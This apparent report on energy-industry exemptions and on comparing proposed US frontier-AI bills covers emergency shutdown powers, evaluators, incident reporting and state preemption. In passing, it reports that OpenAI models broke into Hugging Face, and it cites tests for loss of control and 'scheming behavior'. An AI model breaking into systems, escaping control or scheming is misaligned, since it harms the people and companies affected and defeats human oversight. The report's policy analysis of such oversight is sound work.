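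In early February 1956, with the debate nearly over, Senator Francis Case of South Dakota told his colleagues that he had been inclined to vote for the bill until a lawyer interested in it offered him a $2,500 campaign contribution. Party leaders promised to investigate later and hurried the bill through, 53 to 38. Johnson set up a special committee to investigate only the offer to Case. Senator Thomas Hennings compared this to hunting lions with a pea shooter. His subcommittee would otherwise have investigated.

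Republican leaders urged President Eisenhower to sign the bill and condemn the lobbying separately, but Treasury Secretary George Humphrey, who had earlier supported signing, now argued for a veto (TIME). Eisenhower vetoed it on February 17. In his message, he regretted vetoing the bill "because I am in accord with its basic objectives" (Congressional Record, 1956). He objected to lobbying that was "so arrogant and so much in defiance of acceptable standards of propriety" that people might doubt the integrity of government. He still thought that regulating producers would discourage exploration and reduce the gas supply, but he wanted any new bill to include "specific language protecting consumers in their right to fair prices".

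The lawyer worked for the Superior Oil Company. He later pleaded guilty to breaking the lobbyist registration law, as did a second lawyer and the company. Another gas bill failed in 1958, after the press published a fundraising letter for a Republican dinner in Texas. The letter praised the party's House leader for his help with the earlier gas bills.

Truman rejected the exemption on its merits, while Eisenhower favored the policy but vetoed it because of how its supporters had lobbied. If economists are right that price ceilings helped cause the gas shortages of the 1970s, Eisenhower's veto may have harmed consumers a great deal. But signing the bill would have shown other industries that a president would overlook an offer of money to a senator.

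### Hydraulic fracturing

Hydraulic fracturing means pumping fluid into a well at high pressure to crack the rock and release oil or gas. The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 requires states to control "underground injection", which it defined as putting fluids below the surface "by well injection". The EPA had never applied this requirement to fracturing. It argued that the Act covered only wells whose main purpose was to dispose of fluid, whereas a gas well's purpose is to produce gas.

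The Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) asked the EPA to withdraw its approval of Alabama's program because the state did not regulate the fracturing of coal seams for gas. The EPA refused, but in *LEAF v. EPA* (1997) a federal appeals court held that the definition plainly included fracturing, whatever the well's main purpose. As in *Phillips*, a court had given an agency a power it didn't want.

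The oil and gas industry asked Congress for an exemption. In 2004 the EPA published a study concluding that fracturing coal seams posed little threat to drinking water. Weston Wilson, an EPA engineer, complained that most of the study's expert reviewers had ties to the industry. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 changed the Safe Drinking Water Act's definition of underground injection to exclude fracturing for oil, gas or geothermal energy, unless the fluid contains diesel fuel. Critics call this the "Halliburton loophole", after the fracturing company that Vice President Dick Cheney had run.

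Some exemption was arguably reasonable, since the states already regulated oil and gas wells and the EPA had no strong evidence of harm. But the EPA's study covered only coal seams, and Congress exempted fracturing in every kind of rock just before the shale gas boom. In 2016 the EPA concluded that activities connected with fracturing can affect drinking water in some circumstances, but it didn't have enough data to estimate how often.

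### Electronic energy trading

A futures contract sets a price today for something delivered later. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates trading in these contracts. In 1990 a federal judge in New York ruled that a common type of contract for North Sea oil was a futures contract, which alarmed traders who had assumed it wasn't. Congress let the CFTC grant exemptions, and in 1993 the commission exempted many energy contracts.

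In November 1999 the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC recommended a wider exemption for financial contracts between sophisticated traders. They advised against extending it to commodities in finite supply, because those markets are easier to manipulate. Enron, a Texas energy company that had just opened an online trading platform, lobbied for energy to be included. Congress included it in December 2000, in a law that it attached to a huge spending bill. (People sometimes blame this "Enron loophole" for the California electricity crisis, but the crisis had begun six months earlier.)

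The exemption mattered more in the case of Amaranth, a hedge fund that bet on natural gas. Senate investigators found that in 2006 it held up to 40 percent of some winter gas contracts on the New York Mercantile Exchange. When the exchange told Amaranth to reduce its positions, the fund moved trades to an exempt electronic platform that had no position limits. The fund collapsed that September after losing about $6 billion. In 2008 Congress gave the CFTC power over electronic contracts that help set market prices, and in 2010 it repealed most of what remained of the exemption.

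### Where the sequence broke

| Activity | Ruling that alarmed the industry | Exemption | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas producers' sales | *Interstate* (1947), *Phillips* (1954) | Vetoed in 1950 and 1956 | Congress phased out price control by 1993 |
| Hydraulic fracturing | *LEAF* (1997) | Enacted in 2005 | Still in force |
| Electronic energy trading | North Sea oil case (1990) | Granted by the CFTC in 1993, widened by Congress in 2000 | Congress restored regulation in 2008 and 2010 |

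In each case, a court decided that an existing law covered an activity, the industry organized, and Congress voted for an exemption. The president vetoed only the gas producers' exemption. Their opponents were unusually strong, because local gas utilities and city governments had lobbyists and millions of voters saw the price of gas on their bills. The producers also needed a standalone bill, while the other two exemptions were small parts of very large bills and concerned dangers that few people could see or understand.

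AI exemptions would probably resemble those two more than the gas bills. A household can't tell from a monthly bill that its risk from an unlicensed model has gone up. The House's ten-year ban on state AI laws was also part of a large budget bill, and the Senate removed it only after opponents drew attention to it.

### Stigler's theory of capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry may want subsidies, fixed prices or barriers that keep out competitors, and politicians want votes and money. A small group with a lot at stake can organize to trade one for the other, while the many people who pay for it each lose too little to bother. One way he tested this was to compare states' limits on truck weight in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where there were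 many farmers, who needed them, and where railroads had less to fear from competition with trucks.

The gas bills illustrate the imbalance. Paul Fino, a New York congressman, claimed that the Harris-Fulbright bill would have cost the New York area $1 million a month. If two million households had shared that cost, each would have paid 50 cents a month, while a producer might have gained millions of dollars a year.

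Stigler's theory was mostly about industries that want regulation, and it gives a reason to be suspicious when large AI developers ask for licenses. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". The simplest version of the theory doesn't explain that change, since OpenAI had become a larger incumbent with more to gain from keeping others out. It also doesn't explain why gas producers remained regulated for decades. Sam Peltzman's 1976 extension explains both cases better because it assumes that officials balance an industry against its opponents instead of just serving the highest bidder.

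Capture theory also can't show that an exemption is wrong. Many economists thought the gas producers deserved theirs. Paul MacAvoy's 1962 study of gas field prices found that competition among pipelines to buy gas explained most of the price increases better than monopoly among producers did. The national figures support him. Twenty producers controlled a little over half of the interstate supply, an average share of roughly 3 percent each. Truman would have replied that a pipeline buys from one field, not from the whole country. That is a good reason to regulate fields with few sellers, but not every producer in the United States. *A Brief History of Energy Regulations* (Van Doren 2009) argues that removing federal controls on energy ultimately benefited consumers.

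A drafter should assess the evidence for an exemption separately from the motives of whoever proposed it, because developers will lobby just as hard to be excused from a useless test as from a necessary one.

### How AI companies have influenced particular clauses

Lobbying totals don't show whether anyone got what they lobbied for. Showing that a company influenced a clause requires at least the company's written request and the text of the clause before and after it. A statement from the legislator who made the change is even better evidence.

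In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047, that it would support the bill if he amended it. Among other things, it wanted him to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to stop the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Amendments in August removed the agency and greatly narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, though not all. Anthropic then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

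OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill even after the changes, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Their influence on the veto is harder to establish. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, which is an argument for a broader law. That objection may have been his real reason for the veto or a pretext.

In September 2022, when EU officials were considering whether to treat general-purpose AI systems as "high-risk" under the AI Act, OpenAI sent them a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. TIME later obtained the paper. The final Act doesn't classify general-purpose models as high-risk by default and sets separate duties for their providers. OpenAI's lobbying may have influenced this, but Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, and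 officials could have reached the same view without any of the companies. In late 2023, after lobbying by European start-ups such as Mistral, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for such models with codes of conduct. They failed, though the Act exempts providers of many open-source models from some paperwork.

The changes Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated to New York's RAISE Act are also hard to trace to one cause. The legislature's version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version has no such ban, and its maximum fine for repeated violations is $3 million instead of $30 million. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, but the changes also brought it closer to California's SB 53. Hochul may have been giving in to the industry, avoiding a conflict between two states' rules, or both.

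Spending is a poor measure of a lobbying campaign's influence, whether the sum is large or small. In one campaign against the RAISE Act, the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and several universities, ran online advertisements that The Verge estimated had cost only $17,000 to $25,000.

### Lobbying budgets and election spending

OpenAI and Anthropic have rapidly increased their lobbying spending, according to federal filings. OpenAI reported $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic went from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, but that covers all its lobbying, including on privacy and children's safety. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted €151 million a year in EU lobbying spending by digital companies in 2025, also on all subjects.

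Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants a single light national rule for AI, started in August 2025 with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had put $65 million into its own committees. Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. The largest developers therefore paid for both sides of the midterm campaign, as local utilities and producers had done in the dispute over gas.

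Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Advertisements against him focused on his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than on AI. Olds's opponents had likewise focused on his old newspaper articles rather than on the price of gas. Other legislators who see such attacks on the sponsor of an AI bill may drop clauses as a result, but no filing will show which of them did.

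These figures show that several companies can afford to fight over every important word of a licensing law, though they don't prove that any company bought an exemption. Some of these companies have drafted federal bills themselves.

### Recognizing a lobbied exemption

A drafter can check a proposed exemption for problems that recur in these cases. The simplest check is whether the exemption covers more than its evidence supports, as when Congress used a study of coal seams to exempt fracturing in shale. Another is whether anyone would still monitor the exempt activity. Amaranth could build up its position because the exempt platform had no limits, so an exemption that also removes reporting duties deserves more suspicion than one that keeps them.

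The wording may also describe a company's business better than it describes a safe activity. Suppose an AI bill exempts "any model offered mainly through a productivity subscription". A subscription doesn't make a model safer, so the drafter should ask which companies sell such subscriptions. Timing is a weaker clue, because an exemption that follows a court ruling may be an attempt to escape the law, but it may also correct a ruling that surprised everyone. The Hinshaw Amendment, for example, corrected such a ruling for pipelines that the states already regulated.

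A partial exemption is often the best response. Douglas's amendment would have left the FPC regulating about 200 producers instead of more than 3,000, while still covering most of the gas. The producers' allies defeated it because they expected to exempt every producer, but the bill was vetoed and none were exempted. The FPC then spent years on small producers' paperwork. The equivalent for AI would be to excuse a class of developers from expensive tests but not from security rules or incident reports.

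These clauses would make later exemptions easier to inspect:

> The agency may exempt an activity by rule if it publishes evidence that the activity is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The exemption may not cover more than the evidence does. It ends after four years unless the agency renews it on current evidence. Exempt developers must still report incidents and obey stop orders. If anyone outside the government proposes wording for an exemption, the agency must publish the wording within 10 days, with the name of the person and of any client. If the agency decides that it has no authority over an activity, it must publish its reasons, and any state may ask a federal appeals court to review the decision.

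Subsection (a) would have limited the fracturing exemption to coal seams. Subsection (c) lets rivals and reporters compare a company's request with the final rule, but it doesn't restrict lobbying, which the First Amendment protects. The agency could black out trade secrets and security details. If an agency disclaims authority, as the FPC did in 1951, subsection (d) lets a state ask for review, though the state would still have to show a concrete injury.

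The time limit in (b) would give the companies a new reason to lobby every four years, and it would give politicians who like their donations a reason to keep renewals uncertain. Letting the agency decide reduces this problem but makes appointments to the agency more valuable to the companies, and the Senate's treatment of Olds shows that an industry may try to influence them. A longer period, perhaps eight years, would suit an activity whose risks change slowly, but four years may already be too long for frontier models.

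Congress can also pass a new exemption at any time, and the original statute cannot prevent that. The sponsors can make this harder to do quietly by requiring the agency to report to Congress every year on each exempt activity, including how many developers use the exemption and what incidents they have had. A legislator who wanted to repeal a clause like the Enron loophole would then have some evidence before a failure such as the collapse of a fund.

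## Judging the federal proposals: a worked comparison

Several proposals in Congress would let the government stop a frontier model in an emergency. They differ in who may give the order, what that official must prove and whether a judge must approve it first. Summaries usually leave out these details, which could affect how an emergency turns out.

### Where the proposals stand

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It also dealt with research funding, cybersecurity and teacher training, so as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over part of it. The sponsors split it into separate bills. According to Saxena, eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

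The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised version but had not released its full text by the end of the month (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The July bill is therefore the only complete text to judge. It will lapse when the new Congress begins in early January unless both houses pass it first.

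Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Both announcements came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face. In the Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

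Anthropic and OpenAI have their own proposals. Anthropic confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft is private, so outsiders know it mainly from Politico's description. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal law, but not a draft bill.

| Proposal | Covers | Agency | Permission before release? | Who can stop a model, and on what proof | Evaluators and courts | State laws |
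|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; only bigger companies need audits | Commerce | No, but large developers must register | Commerce Secretary, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Licensed evaluators assess the largest developers; courts review final orders | Displaces rules for developers on disclosure, audits and incidents |
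| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Commerce | No | Nobody | Licensed evaluators audit developers | Displaces laws on how developers build models, for three years |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers of the most advanced systems | Homeland Security | No | Homeland Security, if a system could cause catastrophic harm | – | – |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Energy | Developers must take part in tests but need not pass | Nobody, if the developer takes part | The government runs the tests | – |
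| Anthropic's draft | Developers of very large models with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research a year | Commerce | No | A federal judge, on a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | Registered evaluators review developers | Displaces some rules on disclosure, evaluation and incidents |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Frontier developers | Commerce (CAISI) | Developers must submit to tests but need not pass | Nobody, on the test results | Outside auditors | – |

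A dash means that the point does not appear in published summaries. The FRONTIER Act has no special exemption for universities or open-weight models. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity and information already available elsewhere.

### Which of them are licensing laws

None of the six would require a developer to get a license in the strict sense, because no official could refuse permission for a release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) looks closest. Section 4(k) provides that a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. But this is registration, because the statement only has to name the company, its offices, its main owners and some contacts, and the Act gives Commerce no ground for rejecting a complete one. The fine for ignoring the requirement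 is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is very little for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years.

The Act does create a true license for evaluators, which it calls independent verification organizations. Before licensing an evaluator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to find that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models the evaluator had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless the evaluator had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

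The Hawley-Blumenthal bill makes taking part in government tests a condition of releasing a model. The Energy Department would have to start the tests within 90 days of enactment, and the tests would cover loss of control, weaponization by foreign adversaries and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that cooperated could release its model whatever the tests found. The bill is therefore weaker than the senators' 2023 framework, which called for licensing, although the test results are meant to help Congress choose a permanent system later.

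OpenAI's blueprint has a similar arrangement. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release a model once a deadline had passed. The institute objects that the blueprint's main requirements depend on test methods that don't exist yet.

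Representative Jayapal's October framework may come closest to licensing, since she wants federal charters for AI companies like those for banks. A compulsory charter would be a license for the whole company, but her plan is still an outline. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligence", which they define to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN. The ban would go beyond licensing because no official could authorize such a system.

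### Four companies under the FRONTIER Act

The Act sorts developers into three tiers by their total revenue and total AI spending over the previous three years. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations must report safety incidents and publish a report with each new model. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also write and follow a safety plan, and hire an auditor to check each year that they are following it. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending need a licensed evaluator, who judges whether the plan is good enough.

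Suppose the finances of each of the four invented companies from the threshold section stayed the same for three years. Northgate, the established developer, is in the top tier. Quill earns $20 million a year and spends $2.5 billion on research, so its three-year totals are $60 million and $7.5 billion, which put it in the middle tier. Harbor Bank has spent only $900 million on AI, so it has just the lightest duties, a much better result for the bank than a single threshold would give. Tamar, which trains small models and runs them with a lot of computation, is outside the Act. The Under Secretary could not bring it in by lowering the thresholds, because the Act only lets the agency raise them.

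The totals include a company's "affiliates", but the bill's definition of the term appears to contain a drafting mistake. An affiliate is an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. A judge might well correct the error, but until then Northgate could argue that its directly owned sales company, which has most of Northgate's revenue, doesn't count. Adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would prevent this argument.

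### A dangerous model that has hurt nobody

Northgate released a model two months ago. Biologists working for its evaluator have now found that the model can guide people with little training through several steps in making a lethal virus, including steps that no published source explains. There is no sign that anyone has tried to use it this way.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Northgate doesn't have to file an incident report, because discovering a dangerous ability isn't a "critical safety incident". The Act requires a report within 72 hours of such an incident, which means tampering with or theft of a model's files, loss of control, certain deception by the model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that only the last of these requires anyone to suffer harm.

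The evaluator has a separate duty to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. It arises only if the evaluator determines that the model "fails to achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", and that this failure poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act considers mitigation acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose the evaluator estimates the following for the coming year:

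expected harm = 1% chance of an attack × $2 trillion in damage = $20 billion

expected benefits = $60 billion

The mitigation is acceptable on these figures, so the evaluator doesn't have to refer anything, even though the attack would be one of the worst disasters in American history. The test allows more danger when the model is more useful. The Secretary could still act, because his power doesn't depend on the benefits, but he might not hear of the problem until the evaluator's next regular report, up to six months later.

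*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) shows that the sponsors have used this test since their June draft. Weighing benefits makes sense in a regular assessment, since a model that can help design vaccines will never be free of risk. But in an emergency referral, biologists would have to put a value on everything the model does for everyone. The duty should depend on the danger alone, and the Secretary can consider the benefits when deciding what to do.

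Anthropic's draft also gives the evaluator 72 hours, but they start when the evaluator completes its assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. If the biologists made their discovery in the first week of a six-week assessment, the 72 hours apparently wouldn't start for another five weeks.

The result would differ again if Quill owned the model. The FRONTIER Act requires Quill to hire an auditor but not a licensed evaluator, and the auditor has no duty to refer a danger to the Secretary. Anthropic's draft would require an evaluator for Quill too if it keeps the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework, because Quill spends more than $1 billion a year on research.

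### What the government must prove

The FRONTIER Act uses the same $1 billion and 50-person thresholds as Anthropic's draft. Both come from California's definition of catastrophic risk, which CounselStack reproduces. California mainly uses the definition to tell developers which disasters to plan for. The federal proposals use it to limit when the government may intervene, so the same numbers become a much higher barrier to intervention.

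A lethal virus could easily pass the 50-person mark, so Northgate would contest other points. The FRONTIER Act covers help with a weapon only if the help "is not publicly available". Northgate might concede that the model's explanation is new but argue that an expert could have assembled it from published papers. The Act excludes information available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form", and virologists could disagree about whether scattered papers meet that description.

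The other disputed word would be "imminent". The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". The Commerce Department would argue that the risk is present because Northgate's model is already on sale, even if an attack would take a year to prepare. Northgate would reply that on this reading nearly every dangerous model on the market poses an imminent risk, so the word adds nothing. The department has the better textual argument, but a judge who wanted to give "imminent" some effect could side with Northgate. The sponsors could settle this by adding that a risk can be imminent even if no one has planned or attempted an attack.

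Anthropic's draft reportedly also requires the risk to be foreseeable and imminent, and the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The virus qualifies, but a similar discovery about nerve gas might not, because that list omits chemical weapons. The FRONTIER Act includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons too.

The suspension clause drafted earlier in this report would do worse than either. It lets the agency act only if continued access is "likely" to cause catastrophic harm, and a 1 percent chance of an attack isn't likely in any ordinary sense. A better version would read:

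> The agency may order a developer to suspend access to a model for up to 21 days if it finds in writing that continued access creates a material risk of catastrophic harm, even if no one has tried to cause that harm.

The rest of that clause, on evidence, equal treatment and appeals, can stay as it was.

### How long it takes

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before any technical assessment is ready. It takes effect when Northgate receives it. Northgate first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time. The Act sets no deadline for acting on an evaluator's referral, so the Secretary could also do nothing. If he acts on the day the referral arrives, the longest schedule looks like this:

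| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator reaches its conclusion |
| 3 | The evaluator's deadline for telling the Secretary, who suspends the model at once |
| 13 | Northgate's deadline for requesting a hearing |
| 43 | The Secretary's deadline for deciding, if Northgate waited until day 13 |
| 48 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 133 | A final order issued on day 43 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

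The Secretary can renew a final order every 90 days based on a new finding. Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

This procedure is fairer than the one Anthropic had in June. The order must identify the danger, state what would end the suspension and describe any correction that would help. Congress must receive a copy within three days, and the Secretary must publish final orders. At the hearing he must show Northgate the information he relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order.

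But Northgate can't ask a court to review the order until it becomes final. In the example, the model would be offline for 40 days before a judge could consider whether the evidence was sound. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a judge might never consider it. The Act makes an exception for claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. A complaint that one particular order violated Northgate's freedom of speech may not fit that exception. Courts that apply *Freedman*, which requires prompt review by a judge, could object. Letting the developer appeal at once, while the order stays in force, would reduce that risk.

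Anthropic's draft reverses the order of events. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, Commerce would have to persuade a federal district judge in Washington before the model could be suspended. Published accounts mention no deadline for the department or the judge. The process could be quick, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency. But a contested hearing on virology could take weeks, and Northgate could keep selling the model in the meantime.

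The case for a judge is that the president can fire a Commerce Secretary at will, and Anthropic has already had to go to court to overturn a government blacklisting. In this example, though, a wrongful three-week suspension would cost Northgate some revenue, while three extra weeks of access could let someone finish a weapon. This favors letting an official act first, with a judge available immediately afterwards.

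Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Department would make the decision in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Developers would also have to build the technical capacity to shut down, slow or suspend their systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). This is the bill's most useful addition, because Northgate couldn't answer an order by saying that it needed a month to comply.

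Congress could not pass both bills without reconciling them. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could grant that power only if it expressly referred to the relevant section of the FRONTIER Act. Unless the Kill Switch Act included that reference, Northgate would have a good argument that Homeland Security's order was void.

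The exclusivity clause could also have the odd effect of subjecting officials to fewer safeguards when the danger is smaller. It applies only when they cite an imminent catastrophic risk as grounds for acting. If Commerce instead said that a model might help foreign intelligence services in some less serious way, it could argue that it was still free to use export controls. Anthropic's draft is reportedly broader, and would bar every other agency and officer from suspending a model.

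No proposal helps much if Northgate has published the model's files. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order also covers modified versions and later models trained on the original's output, but it binds only Northgate, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

### Fixing a problem before it becomes an emergency

Suppose instead that the evaluator finds weak safeguards that don't yet pose an imminent risk, and recommends a better filter. Northgate has 14 days to tell the evaluator what it has done or intends to do. The evaluator then has a week to judge whether that is enough, and Commerce gets the result within 30 days of the original report. The Act fines developers up to $1 million a day for skipping these steps or misleading officials, but it doesn't clearly fine them for declining to install the filter.

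Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for holding developers and evaluators to one public standard. But the bill enforces that standard more firmly against evaluators, who can lose their licenses over an unsafe model, while the developer mostly has to explain itself. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". *Congress moves at tech pace* makes the same criticism, that officials could see a great deal but act only on large events. ARI's complaint that no proposal requires adequate safety practices is therefore mostly right about the FRONTIER Act.

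The Act tells the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap. But the phrase appears in a list of rules about evaluators, and a judge who no longer defers to agencies could decide that it gives no power over developers. The sponsors could add a direct duty:

> A very large developer shall carry out each correction that its evaluator recommends, or show the Under Secretary within 30 days that another measure would reduce the risk as much.

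Industry groups think the audits already go too far. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice said the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July text partly addresses this concern by letting developers restrict how outsiders handle their material and redact secrets from published reports. A duty to follow the evaluator's recommendations would raise a harder problem, because the evaluator might be wrong. The second half of the clause above covers that situation.

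The July bill is still a large improvement on the June draft. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* pointed out that the draft would have let a developer that failed an audit release the model anyway, though with disclosure and penalties. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, had criticized the draft but called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) also called it the strongest federal plan so far, but said it might not entirely satisfy safety advocates or large companies. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who warns about AI risk, was more restrained, calling it a "positive step".

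### Whether Anthropic's draft is weaker

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier labs had done, but he considers it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. He is right about the power to stop a model, because the draft covers fewer kinds of weapon and leaves the decision to a judge, whom Commerce must persuade first.

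The draft probably also requires less reporting than the FRONTIER Act. It builds on Anthropic's framework of June 2026, which counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, while the Act counts any loss of control. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in might not have been reportable under Anthropic's definition, but it very probably would have been under the Act. A company that had just had such an incident would have an obvious interest in the narrower wording, but that wording would also spare officials many trivial reports.

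Anthropic's draft is stronger in two other respects. It protects whistleblowers, which the July version of the FRONTIER Act does not. Baker Botts reports that the draft also covers any developer of very large models that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company needs a licensed evaluator only if it has both high revenue and high spending. A legislature could combine Anthropic's coverage and whistleblower rules with the FRONTIER Act's emergency power.

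### What happens to state law

Section 9(b) of the July bill bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. States keep their general laws and can still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

The word "new" could mean either duties that states create after the Act passes, in which case California's existing law would survive, or any duties beyond the federal ones. Judges would have to decide which, probably after years of litigation in several states.

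The clause would also create regulatory gaps. Section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds an AI model of any size, while most federal duties apply only above 10²⁶ operations. A state therefore couldn't require Tamar to report a catastrophic incident, and the federal government wouldn't either. The clause would also displace any state requirement to get "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" before releasing a model, if the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore stop states from licensing frontier models for that purpose, but it wouldn't create a federal license.

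The July bill also has the problem described earlier. Its bar on state laws takes effect on enactment, before the federal system is working. Commerce has 180 days to set up the system for incident reports, and developers have a year to publish their safety plans. The largest developers don't have to hire an evaluator until a year after Commerce licenses the first one able to take on the work. If Congress enacted the bill on March 1, 2027, and Commerce licensed that evaluator nine months later, no developer would have to hire one until December 2028.

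Trahan's November outline would change this to "floor preemption", which overrides weaker state laws but keeps more protective ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That would close most of the gaps, because a state could cover smaller developers, act before the federal rules were ready, or even require a license.

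It would also give up much of what industry wants from a federal law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends heavily on the group's assumptions. The estimate is of little use for judging the FRONTIER Act, which displaces only a few kinds of state law.

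Opponents of preemption instead judge a proposal by the strength of its protections. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said of the June draft that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic took a similar position in June, when it opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework (quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Anthropic's draft would override state rules in the same three areas as the July bill.

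Even if federal law sets only a floor, someone must decide which law is more protective. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act both set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, but they could define an incident differently, so each might require reports that the other doesn't. Comparing the laws one duty at a time, as the preemption clause drafted earlier does, would be easier than comparing whole statutes, which would lead to constant disputes. The revised bill should name the official who makes the comparison and let a state appeal the decision.
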